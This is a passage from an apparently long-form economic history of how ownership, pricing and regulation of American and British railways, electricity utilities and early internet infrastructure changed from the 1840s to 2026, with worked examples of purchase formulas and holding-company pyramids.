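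Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. Courts already treated railroads as common carriers, and the act turned the duties this involved into specific rules. The text in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* required railroads to:

- charge "reasonable and just" rates
- publish those rates and give ten days' notice of an increase
- stop giving some customers rebates or other special treatment
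- charge no more for a short journey than for a longer one in the same direction that included it, if conditions were similar

These duties protected customers but did little for potential rivals. The act explicitly did not require a railroad to let another company use its tracks, so a new competitor still had to build its own line.

Congress also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the rules. For about a decade the commission assumed it could replace a rate it found unreasonable with a lower one. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1897, in a case that began when Cincinnati's Chamber of Commerce complained about freight rates to the South. Gordon (1986) explains in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway* that the judges said Congress would have granted such an important power explicitly if it had meant to.

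The commission could still strike down a rate, but this power had little effect. If it rejected a charge of 30 cents per hundred pounds, the railroad could charge 29 cents, and the commission would have to start again.

A second ruling in 1897, about rates to Troy, Alabama, weakened the commission further. The judges held that competition at the more distant city could make conditions there different, so a railroad could often keep charging the small town more. They also let courts re-examine facts the commission had already settled. Railroads could therefore withhold evidence from the commission and produce it on appeal. Another online history, *The Interstate Commerce Act*, counts 16 Supreme Court cases on the commission's rate rulings, of which the railroads won 15.

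*The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs* (Blonigen and Cristea, 2013) estimates the act's effect from price gaps between cities. If wheat sells for 80 cents a bushel in one city and 95 cents in another, the 15-cent gap is roughly the cost of moving it between them. The paper compares gaps between American cities with gaps between European ones, before and after the act, and finds that the act did not reduce transport costs but made them much less volatile. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* uses share prices to argue that the act benefited both short-distance shippers and some railroads. If so, the act's passage is weak evidence that reformers had defeated the railroads' owners.

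### Effective control of rates

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a hearing that condemned the existing one, a power the Supreme Court had found it lacked. Constitutional Law Reporter's *Railroad Regulation Under the Elkins and Hepburn Acts* adds that the commission's decisions now had the force of law without a court order. Railroads that did not want to obey now had to go to court, whereas before 1906 the commission had to do so to enforce its decisions.

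Owners kept one important protection, the Supreme Court's rule that investors deserved a fair return on the value of their property. Gordon notes in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* that the Court applied this rule because Congress had set no standard for a reasonable rate. In 1910 Congress also let the commission suspend proposed rate increases while it studied them, and in 1911 the commission refused the railroads a general increase.

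About 40 years passed between the first Granger laws and this refusal, which fits the view that owners with money and good lawyers can hold off reform for a long time. But Congress limited the railroads' prices with the Hepburn Act in 1906, when the seven groups controlled 85 percent of earnings, which suggests that concentrated ownership alone could not block reform.

The government had less success with ownership. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up Northern Securities, a holding company that combined two competing north-western railroads, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, with a third line they owned jointly. The Theodore Roosevelt Center treats the ruling as the precedent for dismantling monopolies. But the shareholders received shares in the original railroads, so the same men still had large stakes in both. In 1970 the railroads merged as Burlington Northern.

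### The government as railroad manager

In the winter of 1917, freight cars jammed the eastern ports as the United States went to war. President Wilson took over the railroads at the end of December, and the government ran them as one system for 26 months. It paid the owners an annual rent equal to their average operating profit over the three years to June 1917. Because costs rose faster than rates, taxpayers lost more than $1 billion.

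Railroad unions wanted the government to buy the lines, but Congress returned them to their owners in March 1920, with new rules that favoured the companies in some ways. The commission now had to set rates high enough to give railroads as a group a fair return, and it could stop them from undercutting each other.

The act of 1920 also contained an early profit-sharing rule. A railroad that earned more than 6 percent on the value of its property had to surrender half of the excess, which the government would lend to weaker lines. Enforcing the rule required valuing each railroad, which proved harder than getting the rule through Congress, and the companies fought the valuations in court for years. In 1933 Congress repealed the rule and refunded the little money that had been collected.

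Regulated rates were also slow to fall when other prices did. In the early 1930s farm prices collapsed while freight rates stayed fairly steady, so farmers had to sell more wheat to pay for shipping each load.

### Deregulation

By the 1970s railroads were competing with trucks on public highways but still needed permission to change many prices or close unprofitable lines. Penn Central, the largest railroad in the north-east, went bankrupt in 1970. The government merged it with other failed lines into Conrail in 1976, spent billions of dollars on it and sold it to private investors in 1987.

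The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own prices, while the Interstate Commerce Commission kept some power over rates for customers with no real alternative. Average rates fell by roughly half after inflation over the next two decades, partly because railroads carried more bulk freight over longer distances. The number of the largest railroads also fell from about 40 to six, partly through mergers and partly because the official size threshold rose.

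Ownership may soon become even more concentrated. Union Pacific proposes to combine with Norfolk Southern in an $85 billion deal that would create the first railroad company to span the country. *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger* (Baratta, 2026) reports opposition from workers, shippers and rival businesses. The Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the ICC, will decide whether the merger serves the public interest. In September Union Pacific (2026) announced that the board had refused to dismiss the application without a review.

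### Britain's option to buy

Britain planned for revision much earlier. William Gladstone, the minister responsible for railways in 1844, expected the new companies to become monopolies and wanted the state to be able to act when they did. The *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, gave the government two options over any new passenger line, available 21 years after the start of the year following the line's authorisation. It could buy the line or, if profits had averaged at least 10 percent of share capital for three years, cut fares and freight charges. If it cut them, it had to guarantee the owners 10 percent.

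The price of a line was

25 × its average annual profit over the previous three years

A company with £1 million of share capital and a profit of £40,000 a year would therefore have cost £1 million. At a profit of £80,000 it would have cost £2 million, so the owners would have received the full value of any monopoly profit.

The state could still come out ahead, because it borrowed cheaply. At 3.4 percent interest, borrowing £1 million cost £34,000 a year, which left £6,000 of the £40,000 profit. But a company that earned less than 10 percent, as almost all did, could ask an arbitrator to raise the price because of its prospects. An increase of about 18 percent would have wiped out the state's gain.

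The first options matured in January 1866, and the government did not use them. The act excluded every line that Parliament had authorised before 1844, including several of the main routes out of London. Companies had since merged old lines with new ones, and the owners of a branch could insist that the state buy the rest of the railway too. Parliament would also have had to pass another act to provide the money. The 1844 act left the policy of buying railways "for the future consideration of the legislature", so the option created no presumption that the state would buy.

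Buying the railways was also politically difficult. By the mid-1860s investors had put more than £450 million into British railways, roughly seven times what the government spent in a year, and more than a hundred MPs were railway directors. A royal commission considered the question from 1865 and advised against purchase in 1867, mainly because most of its members opposed state ownership in principle and preferred to leave railways to private enterprise. Rowland Hill, the postal reformer, dissented and proposed that the state buy the lines and lease them out. It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most, but a better price formula would probably not have been enough to overcome the commission's opposition.

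In 1868 Parliament agreed to buy the private telegraph companies for a price equal to 20 years of their profits. The purchase cost several times the first estimate, which probably made buying the railways less attractive.

The same act of 1844 changed fares quickly. It required the companies it covered to run at least one train a day in each direction with seats, protection from the weather and a fare of no more than a penny a mile. These rules took effect within three months, and a company that ignored them risked a fine of £20 a day. Passengers got the penny fare automatically, whereas the purchase option needed a later government to want it, pay for it and win a vote.

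### From many companies to one

The government took control of Britain's railways in August 1914 and guaranteed the owners their 1913 profits. By the end of the First World War costs had risen sharply, and ministers doubted that the smaller companies could survive alone. They considered nationalisation but chose mergers. The Railways Act of 1921 combined about 120 companies into four regional ones from 1923. Shareholders exchanged their shares for new ones, and the companies received £60 million to settle their wartime claims. A tribunal then set charges meant to restore pre-war earnings, but earnings never returned to that level because lorries and buses were taking traffic.

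The state again took control in the Second World War, and in 1945 voters elected a Labour government that had promised to nationalise the railways. A public body took ownership on 1 January 1948. Shareholders received a little over £900 million in government-backed stock that paid 3 percent a year. The amount was based on the market prices of their old shares.

The £900 million in compensation was close to what the 1844 formula would have given. The government had been paying the four companies about £38 million a year for the use of their lines, and 25 times that is £950 million. The owners' income fell to £27 million a year, 3 percent of the £900 million, but the new payments were much safer than railway dividends.

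### Privatisation and the return to public ownership

A Conservative government broke up the state railway into about 100 companies between 1994 and 1997. One of them, Railtrack, owned the track and stations. About 25 private operators ran passenger trains under fixed-term contracts, and three leasing companies owned the trains.

The government sold the leasing companies for about £1.8 billion, and within two years or so the buyers had resold them for about £2.7 billion. These first buyers made most of their windfall by selling, as the Harts did with their mill, so a later cut in leasing charges would have fallen on the later owners.

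Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, in 2001, a year after a fatal derailment at Hatfield exposed the poor state of the track. Network Rail, a not-for-profit company, took it over in 2002, and shareholders eventually received about £2.60 a share for shares first sold at £3.90. Since 2014 official statistics have counted Network Rail as part of the public sector.

Passenger services returned to public ownership more slowly. The state ran the South Eastern services from 2003 to 2006 and the East Coast services from 2009 to 2015, then returned both to private operators. Between 2018 and 2023, Conservative ministers took over four English operators after financial trouble, poor performance or, in one case, a serious breach of contract. Labour's Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 made public operation the rule as the remaining contracts ended. Full Fact's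 *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2025) lists six more transfers since then, the first being South Western Railway and the latest Chiltern.

By October 2026 the government was running ten of the 14 English operators that had contracts with it, and it expected to take over the rest by the end of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways' services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western is due to follow on 13 December 2026 and Avanti West Coast in March 2027. Cunningham (2026), in *When will every major UK rail operator be nationalised?*, gives May 2027 for East Midlands.

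These transfers are cheap because the private operators own very little. They lease their trains and pay to use the track, so the government does not have to buy a company when a contract ends. Most of the trains still belong to private leasing companies, which paid shareholders more than £2.5 billion in dividends over the past decade, according to the Association of British Commuters' *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026). The government has said only that it will consider buying new trains instead of leasing them.

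The Railways Bill would also put track and passenger trains under one public body, Great British Railways. The Department for Transport was still amending it in November 2026. We Own It, which campaigns for public ownership, claims in *Read our letter to Heidi Alexander* that the bill would let private companies back in by dropping the rule that operators must be wholly public.

### What counts as a reversal

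The table compares the main changes, counting years from 1850, roughly the middle of the period when both networks took shape. An earlier or later starting date within that period would move every figure by up to 20 years.

| Change | Years since 1850 | Trigger | What owners received | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Effective rate control, 1906 | 56 | Complaints from shippers and pressure from President Roosevelt | No payment, but a right to a fair return | None |
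| Federal operation, 1917–20 | 67–70 | Wartime congestion | Rent equal to recent profits | One manager, same owners |
| Deregulation, 1980 | 130 | Bankruptcies and competition from trucks | Freedom to set most prices | Rose through mergers |
| **Britain** | | | | |
| Purchase option, 1866 | 16 | A date in the 1844 act | Nothing, because the state did not buy | None |
| Grouping, 1923 | 73 | War and rising costs | Shares in the new companies | Rose, from about 120 companies to four |
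| Nationalisation, 1948 | 98 | War and a Labour victory | Just over £900 million in government-backed stock | Rose, from four owners to one |
| Privatisation, 1994–97 | 144–147 | Conservative policy | The state received the sale price | Fell, to about 100 companies |
| Takeover of the track, 2002 | 152 | Railtrack's insolvency | About £2.60 a share | Same monopoly, new owner |
| Lasting return of passenger services, 2018–27 | 168–177 | Failing operators, then a Labour victory | Usually nothing, because contracts ended | Rose |

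Concentration fell clearly only once, when privatisation in the 1990s undid the nationalisation of 1948 rather than the original arrangement. Even then, many passengers had only one practical choice of operator, and every train ran on Railtrack's lines. If a reversal counts only when it spreads ownership more widely, neither country's railways had a lasting one.

Nationalisation in 1948 transferred the railways from private to public ownership, along with their later profits and losses. But compensation left the old shareholders with most of their wealth in another form, much as the English gentry had kept theirs after selling land. Nationalisation could therefore be called a complete reversal of control, though it did very little to undo the fortunes made from the railways.

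Prices were easier to change than ownership in the United States. Congress limited railway prices in 1906 without buying any lines, and the limits lasted in some form until 1980, when Congress loosened most of them with one law. Private ownership survived two large panics and a period of federal operation, but owners lost their freedom to set prices after about 50 years and regained most of it after about 130.

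British railway ownership did not become steadily harder to change with age. Nationalisation came 98 years after 1850, privatisation less than 50 years later, and the lasting return of passenger services to public hands began about 20 years after that. Once the state owned the whole system, a single government with a majority could sell it. Governments could also take back passenger services cheaply, because the contracts of the 1990s had end dates, after which operators needed a new agreement to continue. The act of 1844 had also set a date, but after its 21 years the companies still owned their lines, and the state would have had to buy them.

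## Electricity: what it took to change ownership

British governments could take back passenger trains cheaply because the operators' contracts expired. Early American electricity companies also held contracts with end dates, called franchises, which let them run wires along city streets. Within about 25 years, many companies had exchanged their franchises for lasting monopolies under state regulation. Later attempts to change who owned the industry succeeded at some levels and failed at others.

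### Private companies and city systems

Edison's first power stations sold direct current, which lost too much energy to travel more than about a mile. Electricity was therefore a local business, and a large city could have dozens of suppliers. According to the legal history *From Insull to Enron* (2005), Chicago had about 30 suppliers in 1892, when Samuel Insull, Edison's former private secretary, took over one of them.

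Many towns were too small to attract a private company, so their councils built power plants. Other councils built them because no regulator could control private companies' prices, or because voters resented the companies' bribes to politicians. The number of city systems grew from about 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 a decade later. It had passed 3,000 by 1923, according to *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019), an article by the US Energy Information Administration.

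More than a third of the city systems then disappeared in under a decade. *History of municipal ownership in the electric-power industry in the United States*, a doctoral dissertation, counts over 1,000 lost between 1924 and 1932. Alternating current could travel long distances, so private companies linked neighbouring towns and supplied them from large stations that made electricity at a lower cost per unit. Cities could rarely combine in this way, and many sold their systems. Alternating current, a newer technology, had changed the early pattern of ownership without any change in the law, but it left ownership more concentrated.

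### A monopoly in exchange for regulation

In 1898 Insull told a convention of electricity executives that competition was frightening investors away. He proposed that each area have a single supplier and that a state commission hold its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit. The public would keep the right to buy the company at fair value.

Few electricity executives liked state regulation until city ownership began to spread. In 1907 their trade association endorsed it, and Wisconsin extended the powers of its railroad commission to electricity. More than 30 states passed similar laws within a few years.

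The old franchises had given cities some leverage. An Illinois city could grant one for no more than 20 years, so companies had to return to bargain for renewal. Corrupt councillors used the same deadlines to demand money. When Illinois briefly allowed 50-year franchises in 1897, Chicago politicians created a rival electricity company, expecting Insull to buy it at a high price. But Insull had already bought the exclusive right to purchase equipment from every American manufacturer, so the rival could not generate any power. He bought the company for $50,000, which gave him a franchise that ran until 1947. Wisconsin's law removed the deadlines, so a company there could operate until the city chose to buy it.

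The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes two explanations for the move to state regulation. One is that the commissions protected customers from monopolies. The other is that rival franchises were already keeping prices down, and companies wanted regulation to end the competition. Insull's speech fits the second explanation fairly well. Yet his price in Chicago fell from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909, before Illinois had a commission and while his company was absorbing its rivals. Larger stations had cut his costs, and he wanted more customers to use their capacity.

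### Controlling a utility with very little money

State commissions regulated local utilities but not the holding companies that bought them. Insull founded a holding company, Middle West Utilities, in 1912, and by the mid-1920s his holding companies served customers in 32 states. Many holding companies belonged to larger ones, in structures critics called pyramids.

A pyramid works because only some investors get a vote. Suppose a utility finances $100 million of assets with $50 million of bonds, $30 million of preferred shares (which pay a fixed dividend and carry no vote) and $20 million of ordinary voting shares. Anyone with just over half of the voting shares controls the utility, so control costs about $10 million.

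A promoter can raise most of that $10 million from other people by creating a holding company, A, that finances itself in the same proportions. A second holding company, B, can then buy control of A.

| Company | What it owns | Total assets | Its voting shares | Cost of controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Power stations and wires | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| A | Half the utility's voting shares | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
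| B | Half of A's voting shares | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The promoter controls a $100 million utility with $100,000, and each further layer would cut the cost to a tenth.

The structure also magnifies profits and losses. Suppose that bonds pay 5 percent, preferred shares pay 6 percent and the utility earns $7 million a year. After paying $4.3 million to its bondholders and preferred shareholders, the utility has $2.7 million left, and half of that goes to A. Once A and B have made their fixed payments, B has about $417,000 a year for its ordinary shareholders, who invested only $200,000. If the utility's earnings fall to $5 million, it can still make its fixed payments. But A receives only $350,000, which doesn't cover its fixed payments of $430,000. A therefore pays nothing to B, and B defaults.

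Real pyramids could be controlled with stakes as small as the one in this example. In 1931, the owners of ordinary shares worth less than 1 percent of the assets controlled each of five utility systems, according to Melnyk and Lamb's *PUHCA's Gone*. By one estimate, Insull controlled more than $500 million in assets with an investment of less than $30 million, though estimates vary widely. By 1932, Insull's companies, J. P. Morgan's United Corporation, and Electric Bond and Share together controlled nearly half of American electricity generation.

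The Depression affected many holding companies as the fall in earnings affects B, and 53 of them went bankrupt or into receivership between 1929 and 1935. In Insull's case, nearly all the losses fell on investors in the holding companies and investment trusts, not in the local utilities. By one later calculation, the public ultimately lost $638 million, about a quarter of the $2.6 billion it had invested, so Kshirsagar's figure of more than $2 billion seems much too high.

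### The "death sentence"

Holding companies had political power as well as money. In 1926 Insull gave $125,000 in cash to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the commission that regulated Insull's utilities in Illinois. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him, and two years later it ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. The investigation took seven years and supplied much of the case for the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935.

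The industry called section 11 of the bill the "death sentence". With narrow exceptions, it limited each holding company to one connected system of utilities in a single region and required it to sell unrelated businesses. It also outlawed tall pyramids of holding companies. Other sections banned political donations by holding companies and restricted what they could charge their own utilities for services.

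Utilities spent $1.5 million flooding Congress with letters, and the House dropped the strict version of section 11. Congress restored a version of it after investigators found that lobbyists had taken many of the names on the letters from telephone directories. President Roosevelt signed the act in August 1935.

More than 100 companies then sued to stop it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforced the act, wanted to keep the death sentence away from a hostile Supreme Court. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, the SEC deliberately delayed the main case until the Court's membership changed and defended only the rule that holding companies must register. The Court upheld that rule in 1938.

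The SEC first invited the companies to propose their own break-up plans, but many of the plans defended the scattered holdings that the act prohibited. In 1940 it began formal proceedings against the largest groups, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the act's "death sentence" provision. The SEC reported nearly complete compliance by the early 1950s.

In the break-up, holding companies shed more than 750 utilities between 1935 and 1950. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) studies a sample of operating companies, 86 percent of which belonged to holding companies in 1935. By 1955, more than 40 percent of the companies that had belonged to holding companies were independent, and independent companies were in the majority.

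### Why the break-up worked, and what it left alone

The act of 1935 reversed the concentration of ownership at the national level, which no railway reform had done, but it barely changed local monopolies. In 1955, much as in 1925, a household could usually buy electricity from only one company, which had private shareholders and charged prices set by a state commission.

Supporters of early action can reasonably count the act as a success because most of the holding companies were young. Of the 57 operating in 1935, 41 had been chartered between 1922 and 1932. But Congress acted only after a crash had ruined many of them and turned their investors against them, as Perez's account would predict. Even then, the act's "death sentence" clause took 11 years to get through the courts.

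The pyramids were also unusually easy to take apart. Each utility had its own local franchises, so promoters had often found it cheaper to buy a utility's shares than to merge it into another company. The SEC could therefore separate the utilities without cutting any wires, and the holding companies could sell the shares or hand them to their investors, so the government didn't have to buy anything. It is much harder for a city to take over part of a single company. In 2020 a study for Chicago found a public takeover of the city's electricity unaffordable, mainly because of the cost of separating the wires inside the city from those outside it.

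It is less certain whether the break-up improved the utilities. Pérez-González followed 291 operating companies from 1937 to 1960, relying on the fact that the act affected geographically scattered groups most. Companies in a group with three-quarters of its members far from the parent were three times as likely to become independent as companies in a group with one-quarter far away. Independence made companies more productive and reduced the energy they wasted. Where the old parent had fought the act in court, independent companies also cut prices sharply. One weakness of the study is that distant utilities may have been in regions that were growing faster anyway.

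*The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney 2012) found that shares in both holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when news made the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 more likely to pass. This is evidence against the view that the pyramids mainly robbed the subsidiaries' outside shareholders. If they had, those shareholders should have welcomed the act. But share prices in 1935 reflect what investors expected, and they don't measure the act's effect on customers.

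Other changes besides the act helped to break up pyramidal business groups. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) identifies more than 50 large ones in the United States in the 1930s, only about a fifth of them in utilities. Nearly all had gone by 1950. New taxes on dividends passed between companies, stronger shareholder rights and public hostility to big business probably contributed. The link to the act is more direct for the utility groups, because they shrank mainly after 1940, when enforcement began.

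### Repeal

The break-up lasted for decades, but the law behind it weakened long before Congress repealed it. In 1977 Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimated that the SEC was regulating only 14 of just over 100 holding-company systems and had exempted the rest. By the early 1980s the SEC was recommending repeal. Congress exempted some small and renewable power plants from the law in 1978 and wholesale generators in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

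The industry kept lobbying, and financiers and free-market campaigners pressed for repeal for more than 20 years before Congress voted for it (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Repeal took effect on 8 February 2006 and left federal and state regulators with less power over holding companies.

Ownership had already begun to concentrate again. The 20 largest investor-owned utilities held 56 percent of investor-owned generating capacity in 1992 and 73 percent by 2000. Insull's old Chicago company now belongs to Exelon, a holding company that bought the main utility in Baltimore in 2012 and the one in Washington in 2016. Even so, Melnyk and Lamb judged that the industry was less concentrated at the time of repeal than in 1935.

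This history partly supports Huang and Manning's worry about owners' political power. The utilities failed to stop the act in 1935, when they were bankrupt and unpopular, but won its repeal 70 years later, when few voters remembered what it was for.

### New owners beside the old ones

The New Deal also changed ownership by creating new suppliers. In 1935 more than 90 percent of American farms were not connected to a power station, because private companies expected to lose money on long lines with few customers. From 1936 the government lent money for rural electricity, and farmers formed cooperatives to build and own the lines. This was much easier than a takeover would have been, because no existing owner had to give anything up.

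The federal government also generated power itself, mostly at dams, and gave public systems and cooperatives priority in buying it. Its largest new supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, displaced a private company in 1939, when it and local public systems bought the main private utility in Tennessee for $78.6 million.

Federal loans and cheap power also helped city systems recover from their losses of the 1920s. The number of city systems has barely changed since the mid-1940s. The EIA counted 1,958 publicly owned utilities in 2017, including a few owned by states or the federal government. The mix of owners has therefore been stable for about 80 years, though it took 60 years of upheaval to settle.

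### Did it matter to customers who owned the utility?

*Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) compared public and private prices in more than 15,000 markets, which covered nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. For a typical household, the price difference was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. Earlier research had found that public systems were cheaper, but it covered only a sample of large cities.

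Kitchens and Jaworski think that public and private owners held down each other's prices. A private company that charged too much risked a public takeover, while a city system that did so risked losing customers to private suppliers, and its politicians risked losing elections. If Kitchens and Jaworski are right, a city could benefit from the option of public ownership without using it. But similar prices at public and private systems don't prove this, because state regulation and the spread of cheap federal power could also have narrowed the gap.

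Some evidence suggests that the threat of a public takeover still works. Wichita, Kansas, gained enough leverage from studying one to win $28 million in rate reductions, according to Legal Planet's *Who Should Own Our Electric Utilities?* (2023). The American Public Power Association, which represents public systems, says their customers now pay 13 percent less than other customers. That is an average across very different places, and public systems have advantages such as cheap borrowing and access to federal power.

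### Who owns American utilities now

The latest estimates of customer shares differ by up to ten percentage points.

| Source | Investor-owned | Publicly owned | Cooperatives | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, 2017 | 72% | 15% | 13% | Not shown separately |
| American Public Power Association | 66% | 15% | 13% | About 6% |
| Ford School, 2024 | 62% | 13% | 15% | About 10% |

The public and cooperative shares in the first row come from multiplying the EIA's number of utilities by their average number of customers. The most recent figures are from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026).

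Most of the difference comes from customers in states such as Texas, who can buy electricity from one company while another owns the wires to their homes. The Ford School counts these customers separately, while the EIA's 2017 figures seem to count them under the utility that delivers the power. The fall from 72 to 62 percent therefore doesn't show that investor-owned utilities lost a tenth of the country's customers to public ownership. The older figure is probably the better guide to who owns the wires. The Ford School may also have swapped the public and cooperative shares, since the other two sources agree on the opposite order.

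Few cities have changed their utility's owner recently. The Ford School counts 65 attempts at public takeover in the past 25 years. Seven succeeded, but two of those cities later sold their systems back because rates were rising. Legal Planet counts 50 new public utilities in 30 years, perhaps because it includes some that didn't have to buy out an existing company.

The most ambitious recent attempt was in Maine, where voters in November 2023 considered buying out the two companies that distribute 97 percent of the state's electricity and running them as a single public utility with an elected board. Both companies were unpopular. One belonged to a Spanish group and the other, though described as investor-owned, to a company owned by the city of Calgary. About 70 percent of voters rejected the plan. Opponents had outspent supporters by almost 40 to 1, but some voters also worried about how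 a takeover would work, and it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the result.

### Britain's 21-year purchase right

From the start of the industry, Britain gave local councils a right to buy out private electricity companies, which the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let them do compulsorily after 21 years. Hansard records that the House of Commons had chosen 15 years as a compromise between the government and the companies, and that the House of Lords extended this to 21. The price was the value of the plant at the time of purchase and, unlike the price under the 1844 railway option, included nothing for future profits.

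Suppose investors put £100,000 into a company, want a return of 6 percent a year and expect the council to pay £20,000 for the ageing plant when it takes over. If they could keep the company forever, they would need a profit of £6,000 a year after repairs. If the council buys the plant after 21 years, they need about £8,000 a year, because they have to recover most of their money before then. If it buys after 42 years, they need only about £6,450.

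The companies said these terms made investment impossible. In 1886 a peer told the Lords that capitalists would naturally stay away if a council could borrow at 4 percent and buy out a company just as it began to pay a decent dividend (Hansard). Two years later Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

Economic historians disagree about how much harm the original clause did. Investors had put a lot of money into electrical companies in the two years before the act, and the shares collapsed a few months after it passed, so many people had reason to avoid the industry regardless of the law. Gas was also cheap, and early power stations were unreliable. Building picked up after 1888, but the technology had also improved by then. The example above suggests that 21 years was a real burden on investors and 42 years a fairly light one, but it can't show which obstacle mattered most.

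London's version of the clause was also flawed because the government gave every company there the same end date, 42 years from August 1889, regardless of when the company started. In 1895 an MP complained that new companies were getting less time with each passing year (Hansard). Companies with only a few years left would have had little reason to build. In 1925 Parliament postponed the purchase of the London companies from 1931 to 1971, in return for limits on their profits.

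### Nationalisation and privatisation

By the 1920s British councils supplied more than half of the country's electricity, but through hundreds of small systems. Van der Werf (2003) attributes the industry's poor performance to these small local monopolies, which dated back to the franchises of 1882 and had little effective price regulation. The problem with the arrangement that hardened in this case was fragmentation rather than concentration.

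In 1926 Parliament created a public board to build a national grid and decide which power stations should run, but companies and councils kept their stations. On 1 April 1948 the state nationalised more than 500 suppliers. Company shareholders received government-guaranteed stock in exchange for their shares. Councils got little more than relief from their remaining electricity debts, so a town that had already paid for its power station received almost nothing for it.

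The state owned the industry for 42 years. A Conservative government sold the 12 regional supply companies in England and Wales in 1990 and majority stakes in the two main generating companies in 1991. Many of the new companies soon made far larger profits than their sale prices had implied.

In 1997 a new Labour government recovered some of the difference with a one-off tax on privatised utilities. It valued each company at nine times its average yearly profit in its first four years or so after the sale, subtracted the sale price and took 23 percent of the result. A company that sold for £400 million and then earned £100 million a year would have owed

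0.23 × (9 × £100 million − £400 million) = £115 million

The tax raised £5.2 billion across all the utilities. But as with the Harts' mill, later owners paid much of it, including the American companies that had bought several of the regional suppliers.

Public ownership has since partly returned, though private companies still own the wires. In October 2024 the government paid £630 million for the company that balances supply and demand on the grid, and in 2025 it set up Great British Energy, a public company that invests in new generation.

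## The internet: which early choices have held

In the early 1990s, the US government was preparing to withdraw from a network that had become the core of the internet. Its decision to leave that network to private carriers was one of five choices that strongly influenced who gained from the internet.

| Choice | Who gained most at first | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private carriers replace the public backbone, 1995 | Telephone and data carriers | Kept |
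| Open technical standards, 1980s to 1993 | New web companies and their users | Kept, with closed services built on top |
| Legal immunity for platforms, 1996 | Companies that host other people's posts | Kept, with one exception added in 2018 |
| Few limits on collecting personal data | Companies funded by advertising | Kept in US federal law, revised in Europe |
| Phone companies must share their lines, 1996 | New telephone and broadband suppliers | Mostly reversed since 2002 |

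### The backbone and the open standards

From the mid-1980s the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a fast long-distance network, or backbone, that linked universities. It spent about $200 million on the backbone and did not allow purely commercial traffic on it. The NSF shut it down at the end of April 1995. Universities and regional networks bought connections from private carriers instead, and the carriers exchanged traffic at points the NSF had helped set up.

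The government had little to sell, because it had been paying a non-profit group that included the computer company IBM and the phone company MCI to run the service. AOL, which sold dial-up internet access, bought that group's network for $35 million. The government set almost no conditions on what carriers could charge or whom they had to connect. In 1997 UUNET, one of the largest, told many smaller providers that it would no longer exchange traffic with them for free.

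The internet backbone is still privately owned, but many of its first owners are gone. WorldCom bought UUNET in 1996 and went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Competition authorities also kept one company from controlling the backbone. In 1998 they made MCI sell its internet business before WorldCom could buy the rest of MCI, and in 2000 they opposed WorldCom's merger with Sprint. The newest owners are the backbone's biggest customers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have invested in their own undersea cables, and by 2020 content companies used about two-thirds of international capacity, according to the research firm TeleGeography.

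The technical standards were a different kind of choice, because any network could use the internet's basic protocols without paying anyone. In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, gave up its rights to the web's software. A few weeks earlier the University of Minnesota had said it would charge some users of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular. Gopher soon faded, partly because people feared the fees and partly because the web could show pictures.

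Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that open standards let Google and Facebook reach users without anyone's permission when they were newcomers, and that both then built closed systems that made it harder for later newcomers to do the same. The open standards have survived. Anyone can still start a website or email someone who uses another provider, but most people can't message a friend on WhatsApp from a rival app.

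### Immunity for platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If a customer posts a false claim about a plumber on a review site, the plumber can sue the customer but not the site. Congress was responding to a 1995 ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

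Companies that host millions of posts gained most, because they could grow without checking each one. People harmed by a post went uncompensated if they could not find its author or the author had no money.

Congress has narrowed Section 230's immunity once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. The Supreme Court declined to reinterpret it in 2023. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that it did not protect TikTok from a lawsuit over videos its algorithm had recommended to a child. Politicians in both parties have called for repeal, but many Democrats want platforms to remove more content, while many Republicans want them to remove less. That disagreement has probably protected Section 230 as much as the platforms' lobbying has.

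### Sharing the telephone lines

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local phone service, where one company usually owned the only wire into each home. It required local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals at prices based on cost. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, also ordered "line sharing", which let a rival sell broadband over a copper phone line while the phone company kept the voice customer. This was possible because the line carries voice at low frequencies and broadband at high ones.

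Sharing a line greatly reduced a rival's costs. Suppose leasing a whole line costs $15 a month. A household's phone bill already covers that line, so the phone company can add broadband without paying for it again. A rival that must lease the whole line pays an extra $15 a month, while one that leases only the high frequencies might pay a dollar or two.

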